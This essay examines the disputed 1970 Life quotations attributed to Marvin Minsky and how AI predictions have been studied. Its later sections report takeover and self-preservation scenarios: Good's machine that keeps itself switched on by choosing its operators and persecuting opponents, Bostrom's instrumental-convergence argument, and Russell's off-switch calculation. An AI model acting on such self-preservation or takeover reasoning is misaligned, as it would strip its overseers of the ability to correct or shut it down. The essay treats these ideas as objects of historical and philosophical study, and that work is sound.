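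Ten years later, in "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?", Minsky sounded cheerful. He answered yes to the title's question and said the robots would be our children. He expected people to replace worn-out parts of their bodies and eventually their brains. Afflictor's *Marvin Minsky*, a collection of blog posts about him, uses a line from the essay, "Such A Future Cannot Be Realized Through Biology", as a heading. The essay's outlook is consistent with his reply, "And why not?", when Darrach asked whether evolution in circuits had replaced evolution in living matter. Calling robots our children fits awkwardly with the idea of them keeping us as pets, but both images describe a future in which machines are in charge, and Minsky is fairly relaxed about it.

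The idea of people as pets was apparently going around MIT by the 1970s. In her 2019 memoir, McCorduck attributes it to Ed Fredkin, a computer scientist there. She writes that "more than forty years ago" he expected mature AIs to find humans dull, and that "maybe they'd keep us as pets". Her date is imprecise, and Fredkin could have been repeating a line from Life. But McCorduck had known these people for decades and had written about Minsky's rebuttal, yet she did not connect the joke with him. Perhaps several people at the laboratory used it and nobody remembered who had started it.

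American Heritage gives another version of the remark, reporting that in 1967 Minsky added to his prediction about a generation that "within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets". If he said this in 1967, he was joking about pets three years before the Life article, and Darrach did not need to invent the joke. The short forecast would also be more believable, since ten years from 1967 is 1977. But the magazine names no source beside the quotation, and someone may have produced it by combining his 1967 prediction with a half-remembered version of the Life article, so it is weak evidence.

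The remark sounds like a joke, because the listener expects good luck to mean keeping control, or at least staying free, and instead it means being kept as a pet. Darrach put it directly after a sentence about computers destroying mankind, where hardly anyone would read it as funny. If he distorted the remark, this is probably how he did it. Life kept the conditions "once the computers got control" and "if we're lucky", so the line could sound alarming without anyone turning a possibility into a prediction. Minsky could also have meant it as both a joke and a warning, as people often do with jokes about their own work.

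Minsky almost certainly thought people might lose control of intelligent machines, because he had published the possibility four years earlier. He probably also said something close to the pets remark, though this is less certain. The remark agrees with his known views and has the conditional form he often used, and he doesn't specifically deny it in any surviving statement. The main alternative is that Darrach heard the line from Fredkin or someone else at Project MAC and attributed it to Minsky, the most famous man there.

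## The forecast as an example of failed prediction

By November 1978, eight years after the Life article, nobody had built a machine with the general intelligence of an average person, so the forecast was wrong, whoever made it. Critics found it very useful because it attached a famous scientist's name to an unqualified promise with a short deadline. People have quoted it for more than fifty years as a warning about AI predictions, often without mentioning that Minsky denied making it.

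### Dreyfus in 1972

Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher whom Rosen counted among the naysayers, used the article while the forecast could still have come true. He did so in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), a book expanded from his first attack on the field, the 1965 report "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence". Flanders (2002), in a student review also titled *What Computers Can't Do*, quotes a passage from the book about the Life article. In the passage, "several distinguished computer scientists" predict a machine of average human intelligence in "from three to fifteen years", and genius level a few months later.

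Nobody in the Life article gave that range. Dreyfus seems to have taken the three years from Minsky's forecast and the fifteen from the unnamed researchers who told Darrach "give us 15 years". This blamed more people than Minsky, but it also attributed the prediction of a jump to genius level to several scientists, when Life had attributed it only to him.

In 1972 Dreyfus could call the forecast exaggerated but could not yet say it had failed, since its earliest date was late 1973. As Flanders presents it, Dreyfus's argument was about honesty. He cited the linguist Noam Chomsky's view that experts have a duty to make clear "the actual limits of their understanding", and thought that AI researchers had not done so. Life's description of Shakey as a robot with an ego would have supported this complaint better than the forecast did, because people could check it without waiting for a deadline.

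Dreyfus might have heard about the dispute over the quotation. In his acknowledgments he thanks Seymour Papert, Minsky's closest colleague, among the critical readers without whom the book would have been "easier to read, but also easier to dismiss". But there is no evidence that Papert saw the passage about Life or told Dreyfus of Minsky's denial.

The forecast fitted a pattern that Dreyfus saw throughout the field. A review of his book in the New York Review of Books summarised the pattern as a minor early success followed by grandiose predictions, disappointment, and then silence. Dreyfus found a similar habit as far back as the philosopher Leibniz, who claimed to have nearly finished a symbolic language that would settle every argument by calculation. Dreyfus compared him to "a modern computer theorist announcing a program about to be written".

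His main argument did not depend on anybody's dates. He thought that researchers stayed optimistic because of four assumptions, all of which he rejected:

- The brain works like a digital computer, with neurons acting as on/off switches.
- The mind processes bits of information according to formal rules, whatever the brain is made of.
- People can state all knowledge in a formal way, even if the mind does not use formal rules itself.
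- The world consists of separate facts that a computer can store one by one, without their context.

A missed deadline is weak evidence that these assumptions are false. Anthony Oettinger, a Harvard computer scientist, made much the same point in his preface to the book. He wrote that Dreyfus took slow progress as a sign of "impenetrable barriers", when it could also be normal on the way to solving very hard problems. The failure of the 1970 forecast is consistent with both explanations.

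### The histories and Herbert Simon

Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI was probably important in spreading the forecast, but Crevier reported Minsky's denial immediately after it, so anyone who read the whole passage would have seen both. According to Muehlhauser, he also wrote on the same page that Shakey "could barely negotiate straight corridors". Pamela McCorduck reported the denial too, so these historians were not the ones who presented the forecast as undisputed.

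That happened when other people copied the sentence without the denial. Crevier quoted the sentence that ends with "an average human being", which is the part that most often appears alone today. But it is also the obvious sentence to choose, so its popularity doesn't prove that people took it from Crevier.

Writers often put Minsky's predictions beside those of Herbert Simon, another optimist of the period. American Heritage, for example, follows Minsky's 1967 prediction with Simon's that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Simon first made this prediction in 1960 with a deadline of twenty years, or 1980. The 1985 date presumably comes from his repeating it in 1965.

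Muehlhauser thinks people commonly exaggerate this prediction too. In the original passage, Simon went on to say that humans would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, including work in rough physical surroundings and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser is therefore less sure that Simon meant a human-level machine.

The context is a weaker defense of Simon than it might seem. Comparative advantage determines which jobs people should do, even if machines can do them all. A machine might be better than a person at both accounting and gardening, but the person should still do the gardening if the machine's lead in accounting is larger. Simon therefore expected people to keep working, but he also wrote that machines would be technologically capable of doing any human job within twenty years. That prediction was wrong, and nobody disputes that he made it.

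### How the wording changed

People copying the forecast have introduced new errors, some of them small. *This week in The History of AI*, a post on the website AIWS.net, drops the word "from" at the start of the sentence and calls Darrach's subject "Shakey the Dog".

Others get the date wrong. *The Ghost in the Goalpost*, a recent blog post about predictions of human-level AI, dates Minsky's three-to-eight-year forecast in Life to 1967, which would put the deadline between 1970 and 1975. The post probably confuses the forecast with Minsky's own 1967 prediction of success within a generation. The mistake makes Minsky look even more reckless, because it has him giving two very different timetables in the same year.

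If the line about pets in American Heritage is a misremembered version of the Life article, it combines two separate statements into a single boastful speech predicting humanity's humiliation within ten years. American Heritage's website gives the piece a recent date, but the subtitle describes thinking computers as "far off", so the text is probably much older.

Some retellings put quotation marks around a loose paraphrase in which Minsky promises human-level computers, with superhuman ones shortly afterwards. The paraphrase is a fair summary of what Life printed, but the quotation marks make it look like his exact words. The article was mainly about Shakey, but other writers describe it as a profile of Minsky. In their version, a Life reporter visits MIT to ask when computers will be as intelligent as people, and Minsky immediately answers "three to eight years". Darrach did not report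 what question he had asked, if any.

The last change is the most misleading because it removes the reasons to doubt the quotation. Readers are likely to assume that in an interview devoted to him, Minsky chose his words carefully and the reporter recorded them exactly. They would be more careful with the quotation if they knew it came from a dramatic article about a robot, by a writer who apparently described a demonstration that never took place.

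### The forecast as data

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), who study forecasts, also cite the Life article in the first paragraph of *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They write that people have claimed AI to be impossible, "just around the corner (Darrach 1970)", or anything in between. They do not mention Minsky's denial. The article is a good example of what the public could read in 1970, but a much weaker example of what experts thought.

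The data came from Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, who searched the literature for the Singularity Institute, later called MIRI. They found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. If a prediction gave a range, he took the middle and rounded down. If it gave a year with a 50 percent chance, he used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median answer.

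This method turns a forecast of 1973 to 1978 into 1975. That makes it easy to graph, but it hides the difference between a confident prediction of 1975 and a wide range centered on 1975. Minsky's later "four to 400 years" would become a prediction of about 200 years, which is clearly not what he or McCarthy meant.

Armstrong and Sotala then measured how far ahead each person had predicted. The most common interval was roughly 15 to 25 years. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34 percent) were 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 others (39 percent). They also found little support for the popular idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life.

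The usual explanation for the 15-to-25-year interval is that it is short enough to make a forecaster's work seem important but too long for anyone to prove the forecaster wrong during their current career. The Life forecast does not fit this explanation. Its interval of three to eight years was much shorter than usual, and it exposed Minsky to embarrassment while he was still in his forties or just past fifty. This famous example is therefore a poor illustration of the pattern that the study found, and even the 15-year alternative in the same article is only at the edge of that pattern.

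The paper also explains why experts should find these forecasts difficult. People judge best when they make similar judgements repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. Nobody has practised predicting the first human-level machine, because it can only happen once. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", meaning hard work and money, from "insight", meaning a new idea. Managers can often estimate how long grind will take, but nobody can plan when an insight will come. McCarthy's joke about needing the Einsteins first meant that AI still needed insight.

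### A film critic among the experts

The paper's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions, depended on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public version of the data had no column for whether somebody was an expert. One of the eight columns recording how each person had reached their prediction was called "expert authority", and it apparently applied both to experts who relied on their own intuition and to non-experts who relied on what experts told them.

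Exactly 62 predictions had the expert label, the same as the supposed number of experts, and Sotala agreed that predictions had probably been counted as people. The comparison had therefore put some people, such as Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, in both the expert and non-expert groups.

Darrach was also misclassified as an expert. The label fit his method, since he was a journalist reporting what researchers had told him. But once the column was treated as a list of experts, a writer of celebrity profiles was among the 62 experts on AI. This one entry could hardly have affected the results, since without it the share of expert predictions in the 16-to-25-year range would still round to 34 percent. But it shows how a quotation can gain authority when a researcher enters it in a spreadsheet without its context.

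Armstrong responded by sorting the predictions again by the predictors' occupation. He gave these figures, which Grace published with her correction. "AGI researchers" work specifically on artificial general intelligence, meaning machines with broad abilities like a person's.

| Group | Predicted 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
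| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. People trying to build a machine with general intelligence expected it much sooner than most others. That might be because they know more about it, or because optimists are more likely to choose such work, but the table doesn't show which. Armstrong thought that every group except "others" still tended to favour dates 10 to 25 years away.

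The organisation AI Impacts also cleaned the data, removing duplicates and entries that were not really about general intelligence, which reduced the total from 95 to 65. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median prediction in the whole collection was 30 years ahead, and all six predictions from before 1980 were shorter than that. If each had an even chance of being above or below the median, this would happen only one time in 64. This is decent evidence, even without the Life forecast, that early researchers who made public predictions were too optimistic.

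After that the pattern mostly disappears. AI Impacts found that predictions made before 2000 looked about as far ahead as those made after. A lesson about the excitement of the 1960s does not necessarily apply to all later forecasters.

In a later paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), the same researchers, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, analysed five cases in detail. These included the original Dartmouth conference and Dreyfus's criticism, but not Minsky's forecast in *Life* of three to eight years.

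### Muehlhauser on the early optimism

Luke Muehlhauser asked whether past hype was a good reason to distrust current forecasts. He concluded that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that some of the earliest researchers did think a human-level machine might take only a couple of decades. But he used the Life quotation mainly as an example of how people exaggerate that hype, and followed it with a list of reasons to doubt Darrach.

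For his conclusion about the early optimism, Muehlhauser relies on Simon's 1957 talk, Good's predictions from 1959 onwards, and what Minsky himself published in 1961 and 1967. His case would be nearly as strong without the forecast in Life.

He also found that early forecasts were more cautious than the usual story suggests. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wrote about people and computers working in close partnership until machines could do the thinking alone. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines might do much thinking of military significance by 1980, which would leave about 15 years to use the partnership. But Licklider added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

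At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky bet that an IBM 704 with the right program could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, asked, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Pierce had told the audience he was not an expert on computers, but neither Minsky nor McCarthy changed his mind.

Muehlhauser guessed at what he would have believed at the time. He thought he might have accepted the hype if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to optimists such as Simon and Minsky. If he had spent more than 40 hours and seriously tried to make a forecast, he thought he would probably have ended up closer to Pierce and Claude Shannon. He also found Dreyfus's 1965 criticisms impressive in hindsight. He admits that he made these guesses already knowing what had happened. But Darrach seems to have been in much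 the same position as someone who had studied the subject briefly and talked mostly to optimists, at least if his account of whom he consulted is true.

Few people published new dates after the early predictions failed. The collection that Muehlhauser used has only three individual forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by David Waltz. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialist knowledge to a narrow job. Researchers who remembered the earlier period tried to restrain that excitement. In 1982 Patrick Winston of MIT said that scarce funding had once locked the field into "ever-increasing exaggeration". At a 1984 panel, researchers warned of a coming "AI Winter", in which disappointment would destroy support for their work.

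The forecasts in the collection are not a fair sample of opinion either. Of the 65, Muehlhauser attributed 5 to the earliest AI scientists, 18 to a close group of futurists from the 1990s, and 23 to one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. He counted the rest as 29, but that would make 75 in total, so he presumably meant 19. People connected with MIRI assembled the collection, and they naturally found predictions by people they knew about.

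### From one failure to current forecasts

Critics still use the forecast against people who expect human-level AI soon. Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed predictions, lists it as a closed case with a deadline of 1978, directly after Minsky's 1967 prediction. According to the entry, which cites an interview in Life, the forecast "relied on rapid extensions of symbolic AI", the approach of programming computers with explicit symbols and rules. That is a reasonable guess about what Minsky would have had in mind, but the quotation gives no basis for the date. Neither the explanation nor the source line mentions that Minsky denied making the forecast.

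Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, a list of 29 predictions whose deadlines had passed by 28 August 2026, is more careful. Keenable notes that Minsky disputed the quotation and that another entry, by Shane Legg, was a statement of probability and not a promise. A shorter version from the same month lists six predictions under the line "From Minsky to Musk". In that version, Keenable adds that a missed deadline "says nothing about whether the technology arrives later".

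That caution is right. The lists also include only failures, so nobody can use them to work out how often AI predictions fail. Somebody who said in 1970 that there would be no human-level machine by 1978 was correct, but would never appear in such a list. The lists also leave out Pierce's scepticism and the people in the 1972 poll who expected the machine to take more than fifty years. Choosing the boldest statement by the most famous person makes the field look much more confident than it was.

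Counting expired forecasts is also a flawed way to judge forecasters, because until somebody builds the first human-level machine, every forecast of it whose date has passed must be wrong. Armstrong and Sotala counted 15 such failures in their data, and they could not have found any successes however good the forecasters were. To judge forecasters fairly, we would need to know how much confidence they expressed and compare their predictions with those of everyone who expected a later date. In 1965, for example, Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" before the end of the century was "more probable than not". Boys Who Cried AI counts this as a failure, although someone who gives events a 55 percent chance should expect 45 percent of them not to happen.

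Critics could reply that Darrach's article contains a second failed forecast. The researchers who thought Minsky too hopeful said "give us 15 years", but there was no human-level machine by 1985, so the error would not be Minsky's alone. This is a better argument than the one about Minsky alone, but it has the same weakness, because the unnamed researchers' forecast also comes from Darrach. Anyone who rejects Minsky's forecast because Darrach was unreliable can't then rely on him for theirs.

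Minsky's 1967 prediction is much better evidence that he was too optimistic than the disputed quotation in Life. He published it under his own name and said he was "convinced", and a generation later researchers had not substantially solved the problem. It is less popular, probably because it is less funny than the Life forecast and has a vaguer deadline.

Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) gives a stronger reason for caution than any single prediction. It describes several cycles in which optimism and heavy investment gave way to disappointment and lost funding. Mitchell thinks one cause is our limited understanding of intelligence, which leads researchers to underestimate what is left to do. This could be true of people today whether or not Minsky said anything to Life. But such delays can end. Mitchell listed "conversational companions" among the long-promised technologies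 that had proved much harder than expected, and within a few years huge numbers of people were talking to chatbots.

Some current forecasts have timelines about as short as the one from 1970. In *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, jefftk (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now estimates that an intelligence explosion will start in 2027, and attributes the estimate to recent progress in automating AI research. Minsky had no comparable progress to cite in 1970. The newer forecast may still be wrong, perhaps because the trend slows or because automating research is harder than it looks. We would have to examine the evidence of recent progress to find out, because the failure of the forecast in Life doesn't show whether the newer one is wrong.

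The history does justify wide uncertainty. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that their results gave strong grounds for "dramatically increasing the uncertainty" in any prediction of when AI will arrive. Greater uncertainty makes earlier dates more likely as well as later ones, though people often take it to mean only that AI will come later than forecasters expect.

### The five tests in 2026

*The Ghost in the Goalpost* compares current systems with the forecast's five tests, which range from reading Shakespeare to having a fight. It says these systems can draft legal briefs, write working code and pass medical licensing exams, but cannot reliably fold laundry, understand a teenager's sarcasm or explain why a joke is funny.

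The results on the language tests are better than this suggests. Chatbots can explain an unfamiliar line of Shakespeare, summarise a scene and discuss why Iago hates Othello. They may partly be repeating the many critics in their training data, but an average person who studied the play at school also repeats what others have said about it. Chatbots can also tell jokes, though often not very good ones. The claim that they can't explain a joke seems out of date, since they have been able to explain ordinary ones for several years.

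Office politics is harder to judge. A chatbot can write a tactful email or suggest how to handle a jealous colleague, but an office politician has to remember favours, keep secrets and choose allies over months or years, and there is no agreed test for this. A chatbot can have a fight in the sense of a quarrel, but a physical fight needs a body.

Greasing a car also requires a robot. If *The Ghost in the Goalpost* is right that machines cannot be trusted to fold laundry, an unfamiliar car would presumably be harder, because the robot would have to find small fittings underneath it and reach them without breaking anything. A factory could build a robot to grease one model of car, but like Shakey among its painted boxes, it would work only in a setting arranged for it, whereas a person can grease many kinds of car. The forecast was for a single machine that could do all five things, so a chatbot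 that understands *Othello* but cannot grease a car does not meet it.

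## The pets remark in writing about AI risk

The forecast's deadline has passed. The pets remark describes what might happen once computers got control, without saying when, so nobody can yet show that it was wrong, and people who worry about AI have kept quoting it.

The remark appears mostly in collections of quotations and at the beginning of talks and essays. Wikiquote's page on Minsky lists it, and the quotation site Quotewise combines it with the forecast. AIWS.net includes it in the short post that wrongly describes Shakey as a dog. *Why We Shouldn’t Want to Be the Pets of Super-intelligent Machines* (Meckien, 2024) uses it to introduce a talk by the philosopher Robert Sparrow.

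| Where | What the remark is for | Forecast quoted too? | Doubt about the wording mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikiquote | A memorable saying, with no argument attached | No | No |
| Quotewise | A memorable saying | Yes | No |
| AIWS.net | A warning against letting computers run vital systems | Yes | No |
| Meckien | An example of a future that would be bad even if the machines were kind | No | No |

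Wikiquote's editors cite page 68 of Life for the remark and keep it out of their "Attributed" section, which holds two lines that other writers credit to Minsky. This follows the usual custom of treating a magazine interview as a proper source. But the page number proves only that Life printed the words. Darrach was also a writer reporting what Minsky had told him, and there are particular reasons to doubt Darrach.

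The AIWS.net reading is fair. Darrach wrote that Minsky and Papert wanted people to solve the problem of control before putting computers in charge of anything essential, although this is a condition, not a permanent ban.

Meckien's introduction presents the remark as Minsky's reply to a question about humanity's future relationship with computers, but Life printed no such question. In the article, the remark follows Darrach's sentence about a computer destroying mankind and begins with the words "Once the computers got control", which the introduction leaves out. As a reply to a broad question, the remark sounds like a considered prediction, but Life presented it as Minsky's description of what would follow one particular failure.

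### Why a kind owner might not be enough

Sparrow makes more use of the remark than anyone else in the table. Many writers on AI risk want to solve what they call the Friendly AI problem, which is how to build very intelligent machines that will keep caring about people. If they succeeded, people would no longer need the luck that Minsky mentioned. Sparrow argues that the result would still be a disaster, because people would still be pets.

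He relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that you are unfree if someone dominates you, meaning that he can interfere in your choices as he pleases, without having to take account of your interests. This is so even if he never interferes. Pettit therefore disagrees with the common view that you are free as long as nobody stops you from doing what you want. A dog may be able to roam the whole house, but only because its owner has left the doors open. On Pettit's view, people living under a benevolent superintelligence would be unfree in the same way, however well it treated them.

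Sparrow thinks that designing the machine so that it could never want to interfere doesn't help if it would still be able to interfere whenever it wanted to. That seems a little strict, since it is hard to see why people should mind what a machine would do if it had a desire it cannot have. His position is stronger if nobody can be sure that the design has worked.

Someone might also object that people already live under governments they could not resist alone. Pettit answers that citizens of a decent republic can challenge a decision and, as a last resort, remove the government. Nobody could do that to a machine that was far better than people at planning. So the disagreement is largely about whether people would keep an effective way to refuse. The Life article had a more mundane version of the same worry, in which people lose that power because switching the computers off would do too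 much harm.

Sparrow opens with the remark attributed to Minsky, but his argument would be equally strong if Darrach had invented the quote.

### Dogs, yeast and gorillas

Claude Shannon made a similar comparison 17 years after the Life article, in an interview with Anthony Liversidge for the science magazine Omni (Liversidge, 1987). A slightly different version appeared in a book. According to *Claude Elwood Shannon*, an online page that reproduces part of the interview, Liversidge asked whether robots would ever be complex enough to be friends of people. Shannon thought they would. He saw no limit to what machines could do and could picture a time when "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans".

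The popular version adds that Shannon was rooting for the machines and leaves out the question about friendship. It was circulating by 1 March 2001, days after Shannon's death, when Fehlinger (2001), in *A sentiment from the late Claude Shannon, via Omni Magazine*, passed on an obituary notice that contained it. In the interview, the remark about rooting for the machines doesn't appear between the line about dogs and the next question, which is about a robot president, though Shannon may have made it at some other point.

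Shannon was talking about friendship, though TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* prints the popular version of his remark under a headline about a warning. He was also rooting for the machines, which people don't usually do when they are warning against something. In Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*, John Horgan, who visited him in 1989, reported that Shannon thought machines could think but doubted that they "would take over". So Shannon could imagine people being to robots what dogs are to people without expecting a takeover.

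Shannon had known Minsky since the 1950s, and both helped organise the Dartmouth conference. Shannon could have got the idea from Minsky or from someone else at MIT, but he credits nobody in this exchange.

The case for a link is stronger for Brad Templeton's essay *If we are lucky, our pets may keep us as pets* (2001). It is about whether the first mind superior to ours will be an AI or an "uploaded" human, a computer copy of someone's scanned brain. Its title repeats the luck, the keeping and the pets, which is too much to be a coincidence. The title probably plays on the line in Life, or on a version of it that Templeton had heard.

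Writers also credit pet comparisons to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and to Elon Musk. A thread of memorable AI quotations on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk, quotes Wozniak telling an audience that "we lost the battle to the machines long ago", but the quotation doesn't mention pets. If either man did compare humans to pets, that would not show he got the idea from Minsky, since anyone imagining life with something much more intelligent could easily think of the comparison independently.

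Other writers made bleaker comparisons than the one to pets. The same thread quotes a 1966 book by an author named Cade, who thought a superintelligent machine might give people no more consideration than a brewer gives to yeast once it has done its work. Another quotation in the thread, probably from I. J. Good, describes an exchange with Arthur C. Clarke. The speaker had compared designing ultraintelligent machines to playing with fire, which had once kept the other animals at bay, and Clarke replied that this time we are the other animals. In *Superintelligence*, an influential book on the dangers of AI, Bostrom (2014) compared people to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas.

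These comparisons differ mainly in how much the stronger party cares about the weaker one. A brewer has no feelings about yeast. People have mixed feelings about gorillas and have often destroyed their forests for unrelated reasons. Pets are the most hopeful comparison because people want them around. But people keep dogs because they happen to enjoy their company, and nobody has shown that a machine would develop a similar taste for humans. The words "if we're lucky" in Minsky's remark allow for this uncertainty, which is a good reason to keep them when quoting him.

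### Self-improvement before the Life article

Good had published a more careful argument about self-improvement five years before Life described a spiral of computers designing better computers. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. He reasoned that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

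In Life, the spiral starts with a computer that can program a computer, which leaves it unclear why such a machine should also be skilled at building one. Good's machine is by definition better than people at everything intellectual, so it must be better at this too. His definition doesn't guarantee an explosion, though, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last, and progress could then slow down even as the designers kept getting cleverer. One reader in the LessWrong thread found the idea reasonable but had always been irritated, with some reason, by Good's "unquestionably".

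Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and he did not present the idea mainly as a warning. He thought people would never have to invent anything else, as long as the machine was "docile enough" to explain how to control it. Good gave only half a sentence to this condition, which covers most of what worried Darrach.

Bostrom thinks Good may have been the first to set out the essentials of this scenario, though others had come close. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the danger, quotes the mathematician John von Neumann in 1949 on machines that build more complex machines. He thought this process could become "explosive" above a certain size. In 1951, Alan Turing expected machines to take control at some stage.

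The timeline also has a precedent for Minsky's point about the Russians. Cade argued in 1966 that any country that built a superhuman machine would want it to make major political decisions. Restricting the machine's information would make those decisions worse, but without restrictions the country would in effect have surrendered to the machine. A country that refused this bargain would risk being dominated by one that accepted it.

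Muehlhauser did not include the Life article in the timeline. He was looking for new ideas, and most of the ideas in the article were old by 1970, so the omission is weak evidence of whether he trusted the quotations when he compiled the timeline. He listed Minsky only for the 1984 afterword to *True Names*.

### Why a machine would resist being switched off

As Life printed it, Minsky's objection to simply unplugging a dangerous computer was that people would depend on it and a rival would gain an advantage, not that the machine would stop them.

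In a 1970 essay that Muehlhauser quotes, Good imagined an ultraintelligent machine that wanted to stay on. It could recommend its own operators, suggest paying them well, and choose older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It might have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people had to watch the machine's motivation carefully, as they should with politicians.

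In this account, a machine could resist without a robot army, at least at the start. But in this passage Good assumed that the machine would want to stay on. Bostrom gave a general reason why it would, which he called instrumental convergence. Whatever a machine's goal is, it will usually achieve more of it if it continues to exist and keeps the same goal. A machine told to run an economy efficiently can't do so after someone has turned it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody programmed it to value its own survival. Bostrom added that getting smarter, improving its technology and acquiring resources would also help with almost any goal.

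The argument partly fills the largest gap in the Life article. Darrach imagined a computer that put its efficiency above its ethical obligation, but he did not explain why it would fight for that ranking. According to Bostrom, it would fight for whatever ranking it had. The argument does not cover how the machine got the wrong ranking, which Bostrom took up in separate chapters. It also assumes a machine that plans ahead in pursuit of a goal, and a program that answers one question and then stops may have no reason to preserve itself.

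Bostrom was also more certain than Minsky that people would not regain control. Life quoted Minsky as saying that people "might never" get it back. Bostrom wrote that an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent people from replacing it and that "our fate would be sealed."

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and the co-author of a standard AI textbook, accepted much of this in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* but thought that engineers could remove the motive. His proposal was to build machines that are unsure what people want. A simple example shows how this works. Suppose a machine is considering an action. It thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the action would do its owner 10 units of good, and a 40 percent chance that it would do 10 units of harm. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected result is

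0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If it switches itself off, the result is 0. Its third option is to leave the switch to the owner, who knows which case is true and will use the switch only in the bad one. The expected result is then

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

A machine that wants what is best for its owner should therefore leave the switch alone. If it were certain that the action was good, it would expect 10 units whether or not it let the owner decide. If it also thought the owner might make a mistake, it would have a reason to disable the switch.

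The calculation in Russell's proposal assumes that using the off switch does no harm. In Minsky's remark about switching off, the computer runs the whole economy, so turning it off would be ruinous even if it didn't resist. People might likewise be unable to switch off Russell's machine without ruinous results, even though it would let them.

Dependence on machines is the least exotic part of AI risk. *Book Review* (2020), a review of Russell's book on the blog Slate Star Codex, called Bostrom's book "unabashedly a weird book" because it took outrageous possibilities seriously, such as an AI that destroys humanity to avoid being turned off. The reviewer thought that Russell had somehow made the danger not sound weird. Minsky's answer about the plug did not sound very weird in 1970 either, but people quote his line about pets instead.

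### The remark as proof of foresight

Some people quote the remark to show that a founder of AI saw the danger coming. The exact wording hardly matters for this purpose, as long as Minsky was talking about computers taking control from people. "Servants" would work as well as "pets". But it does matter whether Minsky himself said something of the kind. If Darrach heard the joke from Ed Fredkin and attributed it to Minsky because he was more famous, it is evidence about Fredkin rather than Minsky.

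For the remark to be evidence that Minsky was worried, he must also have meant it. A joke told to a magazine is weak evidence of a person's considered view, because people choose jokes for being funny and reporters print the best ones. Suppose that half of the researchers who were seriously worried about losing control would make such a joke in a long interview, and that a quarter of the others would too. Hearing the joke would then only double the odds that the speaker was worried. The true proportions are unknown, but Shannon is a real example of a researcher who compared people to dogs and doubted that machines would take over.

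The remark deserves some weight. Worried people joke about what worries them, and Life printed this joke among quotations in which Minsky was plainly serious, including the one about warning the Pentagon. But those quotations also come from Darrach, so they make the remark look more serious only to readers who already trust him.

The pets remark and the forecast come from the same reporter and the same article. This is a further difficulty for anyone who quotes the remark as a warning but dismisses the forecast as a misquotation, and for critics who laugh at the forecast but ignore the remark. The forecast is more doubtful, however, because Minsky specifically denied it and it conflicts with his other statements. It is reasonable to trust the remark more for those reasons, but not to favor either quotation because it suits an argument.

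Even if Minsky made the remark and meant it seriously, it would not quite amount to foresight. Computers had not taken control of humanity by 2026, so the remark could show at most that he thought they might. It would also be very weak evidence of how likely this was, because he gave no probability or date, and his authority as a founder of the field does not make up for that. In 1967 he was convinced that most of AI would be solved within a generation, which is another reason for caution in relying on the remark.

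### The remark and the claim that the founders ignored risk

Bostrom made the opposite claim about the field's early researchers. He wrote that most of them did not consider that their work might be risky, and that they gave "no lip service—let alone serious thought" to any safety concern about artificial minds and "potential computer overlords". He found this astonishing even by the standards of the time. On the next page he described Shakey as a robot that combined logical reasoning with perception, but he did not mention there that Life had used it to introduce a long article about computer overlords.

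The pets remark is a fairly good counterexample to the first half of the claim, because even a joke counts as lip service and Minsky probably said something like the line. It is almost useless against the second half, because one sentence to a reporter, whatever its wording, does not demonstrate serious thought.

Bostrom also wrote "for the most part", so a single exception does not refute his claim. The 1972 poll is more relevant. About as many of the computer scientists who answered saw a substantial risk of a takeover as saw a negligible one, so they had at least considered the possibility. But answering a questionnaire takes less thought than writing a paper, and few of the 67 people in the poll can have been founders of the field.

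Minsky's signed 1966 article on self-improvement and control, whose wording nobody disputes, is better material than the pets remark for anyone who wants to cite him against Bostrom. The article is also enough to show that he thought of the danger early. LessWrong's short history of thought about AI risk dates his worry to 1984, when he wrote about how hard it is to tell a machine what we really want. That date may be right for that particular problem, but it is at least 18 years too late for his concern about control in general.

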